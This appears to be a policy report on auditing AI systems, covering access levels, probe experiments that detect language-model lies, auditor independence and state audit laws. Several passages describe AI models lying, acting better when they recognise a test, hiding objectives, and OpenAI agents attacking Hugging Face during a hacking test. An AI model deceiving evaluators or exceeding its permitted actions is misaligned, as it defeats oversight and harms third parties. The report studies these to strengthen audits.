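| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
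| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In each case, the lowest level of access covered only the model's final answer. The next level added scores or probabilities. Further levels added the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

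### Estimating a fairness gap

The classifiers in the first experiment gave yes-or-no predictions about imaginary people from two groups. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. For a hiring tool, it would be the gap between the two groups' selection rates. The researchers trained some classifiers to have small gaps and others to have large ones.

Internal access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. Larger probes also reduced the error, especially with plenty of data.

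This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees. The main difficulty is sampling error. Suppose an auditor makes *m* queries for each group and subtracts one selection rate, *s*₂, from the other, *s*₁. The typical error is:

standard error = √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*m*]

When an auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates and both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 0.50 with two queries per group, 0.10 with 50, and 0.01 with 5,000. Inspecting the model's internals does little to reduce the number of queries needed. An auditor who only wants to know the size of a gap should therefore ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

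The experiment was easier than a real audit, though, because the researchers drew the auditor's queries from the same population they used to calculate the true gap. An auditor of a hiring tool would need a realistic set of applications for the job, and New York's experience shows that employers may not have the data or may not share it. The experiment also did not test whether internal access helps to find the cause of a gap, which an employer often needs to know before it can fix the gap.

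### Detecting substituted answers

In the second experiment, the developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction changed but the response still looked plausible. The probe had to distinguish these substituted responses from honest ones.

The researchers measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

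The probes scored about 0.50 when they had only predictions, regardless of probe size or the number of queries. Almost any application could receive a "yes", so an auditor can't tell from the answer alone whether the model gave it. To spot a substitution, the auditor would have to know what the model should have said, which would in effect require a copy of the model.

More access helped because a response that includes scores and hidden layers must be consistent with the input in many more ways. Seeing the model's raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first by another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer, closest to the input, probably retains details that later layers discard. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

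Even with these gains, the average was only about 0.69, so full internal access fell far short of guaranteeing that auditors would detect cheating. That average includes auditors with very little data, and the best combinations did better. The result also depends on how carefully the imaginary developer cheated. In a cruder version of the experiment, auditors could detect nearly every substitution from the raw score alone.

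### Detecting lies by language models

The third experiment used four existing language models: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers took transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection. In each transcript, a user asked a model whether a statement was true, and the model's instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model answered wrongly when told to deceive but correctly otherwise. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

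Internal access helped a lot, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer of the model and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of one model could require too much or too little access to another.

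The researchers then tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, such as the model denying that it knew something when the user had stated a harmful purpose, or making a false claim about itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds.

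Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned features of the particular situation, such as traces of the instruction to deceive, instead of something common to all lies. An auditor would usually not know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so the 0.67 is probably a better guide to a real audit than the 0.99.

### What the simulations can show

All three experiments are simulations, and the first two are very simple. Their classifiers use five input variables and artificial data, whereas a real hiring tool may process whole résumés. The language models are much more realistic, but the researchers tested them on only one task and with benchmark transcripts. They also had thousands of labelled examples to train their probes, but an auditor investigating a new system may have none. The main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes the probes look better than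 they would in a typical run. However, a better method of analysis might achieve more with the same resources.

The results support black-box audits for some purposes and greater access for others. They do not refute Casper and colleagues, whose objections mostly concern rare failures, hidden abilities and explanations, which the fairness experiment did not test. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) that supports deeper access. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

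A law that simply requires "white-box access" could provide too much access for a bias audit that only measures selection rates, and too little for an investigation that also needs logs and staff interviews. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power for each type of audit. New York's rules contain little on any of these.

### When the auditor gets special treatment

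Cen and Alur see an advantage in auditing software rather than people. Recruiters who know they are being audited can hide their preferences, but Cen and Alur consider the results of a black-box test guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the company lets the auditor query the same system that customers use. The second experiment, which Cen helped design two years later, does not make that assumption.

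A company that can tell an auditor's queries from a customer's can answer the two differently. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of doing something similar by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI developer has a motive to do the same if a bad audit could drive away customers.

The results can also mislead without anyone planning to cheat. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Language models can often recognise that they are being evaluated, according to a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that Goyal and colleagues cite. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results would mislead its developer as well as the auditor.

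An auditor can compare the audit with logs of real use by resubmitting a random sample of past applications and checking the new results against the original ones. If a hiring tool recommended 40% of these people at the time and recommends 55% of them during the audit, the company has to explain the difference. There may be a good reason, such as a software update. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would need to compare rates over many applications rather than individual answers.

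This check works only if the logs are complete and genuine. An employer that uses the tool may have its own copy, which the auditor could compare with the vendor's. Goyal and colleagues suggest deployment logs for future experiments but did not test them, so it is unclear how much manipulation the check would catch.

Auditors can send some unannounced queries through ordinary customer accounts and keep their test cases secret. Internal access also helps, though a determined company could falsify internal data too. Brundage and colleagues think audits thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company are not yet feasible.

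### Why developers refuse access

Developers worry that giving auditors access could expose trade secrets and personal data and weaken security. Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably a developer's most valuable intellectual property, because it amounts to instructions for building the product. Training data and logs may contain information about people who never agreed to share it with an auditor. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model, and Casper and colleagues note that further training on a few harmful examples can remove almost all of a language model's safeguards.

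Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out features of a model, extract some of its training data or train a competing model on its answers.

Some laws reflect these concerns. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and requires the auditors to keep what they learn confidential.

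These are good reasons not to email an auditor a copy of the model, but less convincing reasons to refuse supervised inspection. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors study a model without being able to take it away. An auditor can send analysis programs to the developer's computers and receive only the results. The developer can supply a mock version of the model and data to help the auditor write those programs. Auditors who need full access can work in a secure room at the company. International nuclear inspectors already work on site, and their agency employs more than 300 of them.

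A company can also give different auditors different access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and financial records on the company's normal systems. Technical specialists would examine model weights and security incidents in "clean rooms" with no outside network connection and no way to export data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive for auditors to see themselves.

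Confidentiality agreements also offer protection, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may be less of a risk than the developer's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But they doubt that, without legal support, companies could enforce secrecy on visiting auditors as effectively as on employees. Secure remote access is also difficult to design, since some calculations can reveal enough about a model for someone to reconstruct it.

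The security argument is much stronger for frontier models than for most hiring software, because a thief could do far more damage with a model that can find weaknesses in computer systems than with one that ranks résumés. Google resisted access on different grounds when it lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

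Besides protecting a model, secrecy can keep the public from learning what an auditor found. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. In response, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter listing conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The next month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets.

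### Protection for outside testers

Outsiders who test a product without the developer's cooperation avoid such agreements, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. This is a particular problem for unannounced tests through customer accounts, which are useful because the company does not know about them.

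Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who test systems in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support a limited version that would protect only auditors who follow established good practice and would preserve remedies for people who are harmed. A vague definition of good faith would leave cautious researchers unsure whether the rule covered them, while a very broad one could protect people who were careless with personal data.

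Auditors would still need resources that a safe harbour would not give them. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluations that Adan and colleagues describe, calls for at least open-ended queries and ideally access to model internals. It also calls for enough time and computing power to follow up on early results, and for freedom to choose the methods and present the findings.

Adan and colleagues found that people can contribute substantially to an evaluation without this kind of control. In a 2025 international exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute created new tests for fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. An institute in that position may be unable to repeat a test or investigate a surprising result by itself.

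### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

After a serious incident, a developer may agree to let outsiders investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets out the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

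Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help.

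METR has separately described what a full investigation of such an incident would need, as The Decoder reported. The table compares this with what the researchers got.

| | Terms of the OpenAI inquiry | What METR says a full investigation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | No queries to the main model involved | The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened |
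| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | The ability to interview staff |
| Time | Six days on site | Possibly weeks or months |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test an explanation by running the model again.

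The researchers depended on OpenAI to select and supply the data. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. METR says the broader set led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

The researchers also needed computing power. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so AI agents did most of the analysis. OpenAI let the researchers use its models for free, which METR estimates took about $400,000 in credits, and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without this help, three people could have read only a tiny part of the material in six days.

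OpenAI agreed to let METR publish the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

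## What makes an auditor independent, and who will audit the largest developers?

Access lets an auditor find problems, but the auditor must also be willing to report them. The company being audited usually chooses its auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor with a reputation for harsh reports may lose clients to a more lenient one. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants repeat business can give the company the benefit of the doubt on every close call.

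New York's bias-audit law lets a company pay for its own audit. Outsiders usually see the auditor's figures but not the data behind them, so they can't easily measure how much this payment distorts the results. The effect is easier to study in pollution audits, because another engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions after an auditor reports that they are within the legal limit.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

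*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers put about half of the 473 plants, selected at random, under new rules. The regulator assigned these plants' auditors by lottery, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers re-measured some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

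Under the old system, suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. About 29% of their reports on particulate matter (soot and dust) wrongly showed that a plant complied. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but clear improvement. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their competence.

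The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The lottery and the central pool removed auditors' reason to please the plant, and the repeat measurements gave them a reason to be careful.

The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, but the remedy suits some audits better than others. It suits bias audits of hiring tools because a second auditor can recalculate the results from the same records. New York City could keep a list of qualified firms, assign them by lottery, pay them from a levy on employers and recheck a sample of their results. The city already has at least 11 auditors, which is enough for a lottery.

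An audit of a frontier developer is harder to repeat. Two competent teams can reasonably disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the model may have changed before the second team arrives. Few organisations could do such an audit, so there would be few to choose from by lottery. Honest reports also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator could order a plant to close, whereas New York's law has no such consequence for a bad ratio.

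### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union already requires audits that cover algorithms. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo and pay for an audit every year. The company picks the auditor, but the auditor must not have provided it with other services on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after. The auditor also may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

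The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor makes recommendations, the platform has one month to explain how it will carry them out or why it will not.

In late 2024, platforms published the first audit reports, most of them by large accounting and consulting firms. The reports included negative findings, so an auditor paid by the company doesn't necessarily approve everything. But they were more informative about clear duties, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements, than about what the algorithms do to users. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, and there is no agreed test of whether a recommendation algorithm meets that standard. An auditor can much more easily check that the company has a documented process for managing the risk. Some auditors also gave no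 opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, and these duties were among the most disputed.

These audits show that restrictions on an auditor's fees and other business do not specify what the auditor should test. If the standard is vague, even a fully independent auditor may review only paperwork.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions about a frontier developer. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the researchers stress the uncertainty in these figures.

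| Level | Time and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
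| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or involves several parties, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody anticipated, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

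At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, such as samples of training logs and interviews with staff in several departments. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system, process or decision. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections of buildings, physical tests of chips and several separate audit teams. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms-control treaties and think it might one day be needed for a safety agreement between the United States and China.

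For now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

Inquiries do not always fit one level. METR's inquiry at OpenAI was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but it drew on conversations with staff and internal records OpenAI had selected. The levels help here because they separate how much an auditor sees from how much it must take on trust.

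The levels apply to a whole company, because an accurate report on one product can give a false impression of its developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot but not a riskier version that the company built for one customer or uses internally.
- The company changes a filter, or connects the model to a new tool, after the audit.
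- The auditor tests components separately, and they cause harm only in combination.
- The public product is secure, but a thief could steal the model from the company's poorly protected research computers.

A bias audit asks a narrower question and often does not need such a wide scope.

### Rules on payment, disclosure and changing jobs

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that companies couldn't shop around for a less demanding auditor. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before working on matters where they had a conflict of interest.

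The rules become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor only has to make ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, waiting periods apply and the auditor must have several sources of income. The requirement that somebody other than the audited company pay for the audit starts only at AAL-3.

The two levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now would therefore keep the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Readers would learn of the conflict through disclosure, but the auditor would still want to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and several of their other ideas could help in the meantime. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board created after the Enron scandal, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it re-examined a sample of audits, it could do for AI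 what the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. They also propose that auditors count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for firms that could sell audits or insurance. They would benefit if audits became compulsory. However, the proposal openly discusses the limits of cheap audits, which would be surprising if its purpose were to sell them.

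### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Senate Bill 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in early July 2026. California and New York had already made large developers publish safety information and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm note, presents the audits as a move from transparency to verification.

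The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets these criteria, whichever is later.

The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the Act requires the company to publish. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specifically mention queries to the model, its weights or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that these are reasonably necessary, but the Act has no procedure for resolving such a dispute.

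The auditor must then write a report on whether the company has "substantially complied", explaining any important deviation and assessing the company's internal controls in detail. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods they used and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Such a report is much more detailed than New York's table of ratios, which makes poor work easier to spot.

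Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. If officials ask for the report, the company may redact their version on the same grounds, so the state may have to decide whether to investigate without seeing the auditor's most sensitive findings. The company must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so a later investigation might still obtain it.

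A company that skips the audit, fails to publish it or breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit costs about the same amount, so the penalty alone gives a company little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit. Bad publicity and the higher penalty for a second violation may matter more.

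Under the Act, the state can also let developers follow a future federal law or standard instead, but only if that law or standard requires independent audits that are at least roughly equivalent.

### How independent will the Illinois auditors be?

The Illinois Act forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

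The company still chooses its auditor, and a ban on payment by results does not stop it from hiring a more agreeable one the following year. The Act has no waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, no limit on how many years one firm can audit the same company, and no licensing of auditors. It is also unclear whether an auditor that sells the company other services has a "financial interest" in it. On each of these points, platform auditors in the EU face either the same conflict or stricter rules.

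Illinois could fix part of this fairly easily. The Act already requires large frontier developers to pay their share of the state's cost of administering the law. The legislature could expand that fee to fund a pool for paying auditors, and let the state agency assign them, as the regulator did in Gujarat. Developers would still pay for the audits but would no longer choose their auditors.

### Do the new audits cover discrimination?

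Illinois auditors will check compliance with the section of the Act that requires companies to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

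The Illinois audit does not cover discrimination. Suppose hundreds of employers screen applicants with tools built on one general-purpose model, and the model wrongly marks down a million older workers. The developer could still get a clean audit report, because nobody dies, no single incident occurs, and the model does none of the things on the list.

Even within its scope, the audit largely checks whether a company kept its own promises. The framework has to cover ten topics, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but the company fills in the details. If the company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that it did, but the auditor has no clear power to reject a danger threshold that is set very high. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own framework also has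 a reason to promise as little as possible.

There are some checks on this. Anyone can read the framework, and a company that materially changes it must publish its reasons within 30 days. When assessing internal controls, the auditor could also find that nobody senior is responsible for safety, even if the company has technically kept its promises.

The Digital Services Act has a wider scope because it requires large platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. But it does not cover hiring tools. Brundage and colleagues propose four risk categories: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. Unfair treatment of job applicants could arguably fall under unintended behaviour, but it is not a named category.

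New York requires a bias audit of the finished hiring tool but not of the general-purpose model inside it. Illinois will require an audit of the company that made the model, but the auditor does not have to look for bias. Both audits could therefore be completed without either auditor examining whether the model caused a disparity in the hiring tool.

### California's verification bodies and Virginia's study

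California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI models and systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The laws concern who can carry out an assessment and do not require developers to undergo one, although a CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that they do.

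A developer might still volunteer for an audit if customers or insurers asked for proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create such demand by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. But if audits are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide may opt out.

The registry could help clients find auditors and the public find out who they are, neither of which is easy in New York. AB 1405 gives the state until 1 January 2029 to set it up, according to a summary by CalMatters Digital Democracy. Registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is any good. An earlier version of the bill would also have set minimum standards for any AI audit carried out under a state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Those standards would have applied to bias audits as well as audits of catastrophic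 risk.

Virginia has moved more slowly. Its bill HB 797 orders a study and does not make any developer undergo an audit.

### Too few auditors

Legislators have worried for some time that there won't be enough auditors. A draft of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, would have required yearly third-party audits, but only from 2030. A California Assembly committee explained that the delay would give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law omitted the audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. The Illinois requirement takes effect two years before the one in the California draft would have, and a year before California's registry has to exist.

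There will be few audits, because few companies train models this large and earn this much. That makes independence harder to achieve. Suppose a firm audits three frontier developers for $1 million each. If it loses one, it loses a third of its income from this work and may not find another developer to audit. A large accounting firm could absorb the loss more easily, but it might also hope to sell the developer tax advice or consulting worth far more than the audit.

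Finding experts creates a similar problem, because people who know how frontier models fail have often worked at the companies that build them, or hope to. A long waiting period would protect independence but exclude some of the best-qualified auditors, when audit firms are already competing for staff with much richer AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could assemble a team from several organisations, with separate specialists in security, biology and governance. That would ease the shortage, since no single firm would need every skill, but somebody would have to check each specialist for conflicts of interest.

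Auditors also lack established standards. The Illinois Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have written standards to consult, but for frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for work between developers and outside assessors as only just emerging. Two firms could therefore audit the same developer under the Act, do very different amounts of work and both claim to have followed best practice. A developer that wanted an easy audit could hire the firm that does less.

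Finally, a yearly audit suits some parts of a company better than others. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing things, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model's everyday behaviour. The Illinois schedule suits only the slow-changing things. A developer could pass its audit in January and release a very different model in March, and the auditor might not examine it until the following year. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessment of the new model, but no outsider would have to check it before release.

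### Evaluators inside the company

One response to both shortage and speed is to station evaluators inside the developer, where they can watch decisions as they happen. A visiting auditor might never learn that staff had met to discuss a worrying test result. An embedded evaluator could attend the meeting, ask to see the logs that afternoon, and notice if the final safety report leaves the result out.

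Evaluators who spend months in a developer's office may also come to see things as their hosts do. They depend on the staff for explanations and on the company for computers and security passes, and some will hope for a job there. METR's researchers relied on extra time and free computing power from OpenAI, and a company can withhold such help from an evaluator it dislikes.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate AI audit.

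The group was due to report in November. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would require such evaluators. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill, says in his commentary *RTFB* (2026) that AB 1 and a companion bill carry out the recommendations of the Newsom administration's report and in places go further.

The main change in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) is that the state would assign evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Of these proposals, it comes closest to the lottery in Gujarat, because the developer would no longer choose who examines it. How well it works will depend on who pays the evaluators, how long they stay at one company, and whether they can report to the state without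 the company's permission.

The spending test would also cover laboratories that spend billions on research but sell almost nothing. Their revenue is too low for Illinois to require an audit, even if their models are among the most powerful in the world. Mowshowitz adds that AB 1 would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

Bauer-Kahan argues for the bill on the grounds that the public now relies on companies to volunteer bad news. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report to the state. AB 1 would widen the definition of a reportable incident and shorten the deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger. Embedded evaluators could help enforce these rules, because they might see an incident that the company preferred to call minor. The state's emergency services office could also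 order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). That power would make an evaluator's warning much more likely to have an effect than a paragraph in an annual report.

The companion bill, SB 27, would give independent verifiers the more technical task of checking monthly reports that developers would have to publish on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take a company's figures largely on trust. If the bill passes soon, it may require a check that few auditors know how to do well.

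AB 1 is mainly about catastrophic risk, and Mowshowitz says it would extend that category to AI systems that improve themselves. A state-assigned evaluator might find evidence of discrimination, but that is not the purpose of the job. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, also threatens the bill because it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when Newsweek reported on the California bills, but if Congress passed it as written, it could block some of their requirements before any evaluator started work.

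## What can an impact assessment require of a developer?

An impact assessment can begin while a system is still being planned, whereas an auditor needs a system to examine. Most laws list the topics an assessment must cover but let the company decide how much evidence to give for each answer. A developer can therefore comply by describing its system in reassuring terms instead of testing it thoroughly.

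### A tenant-screening score, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell landlords a score from 0 to 100 that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent on time. The model will use the applicant's income, credit history, past eviction cases and current postcode. The table shows an assessment of this score. Its third column gives answers the developer could write without testing anything.

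| Step | Question | Answer without a test | Answer with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What does the score predict, and what will landlords do with it? | It helps landlords find reliable tenants | It predicts two missed payments in a year, and landlords will normally reject anyone below 60 |
| Affected groups | Who could lose a home because of it? | All applicants | The ethnic mix of renters in each city, and the number with little credit history |
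| Data | What else does each variable reveal? | The model does not use ethnicity | How accurately the variables, taken together, predict ethnicity |
| Foreseeable harms | What happens when the score is wrong? | Some applicants may have to look elsewhere | The share of reliable tenants in each group whom the score would reject |
| Tests | How does the score perform for each group? | We take bias seriously and will monitor it | Acceptance and error rates by group, with and without each variable |
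| Mitigations | What will the developer change? | The landlord makes the final decision | The model no longer uses postcode, and the developer has repeated the tests |
| Sign-off | Who can stop the launch? | The product team has approved it | A named director outside the sales team, who applies a limit set before the tests |
| Publication | Who can read the results? | A summary is available on request | Results by group, with sample sizes and the software version |
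| Review | When will the developer look again? | Every year | Every year, and whenever the model changes or the company enters a new city |

The question about data is the likeliest to expose a proxy for ethnicity. A vendor can truthfully say that its model does not use ethnicity even if postcode carries much of the same information. Say the model takes 10 points off applicants from postcodes where many tenants have fallen behind with the rent, and that 60% of Black applicants but only 15% of White applicants live in those places:

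average deduction for Black applicants = 0.60 × 10 = 6 points

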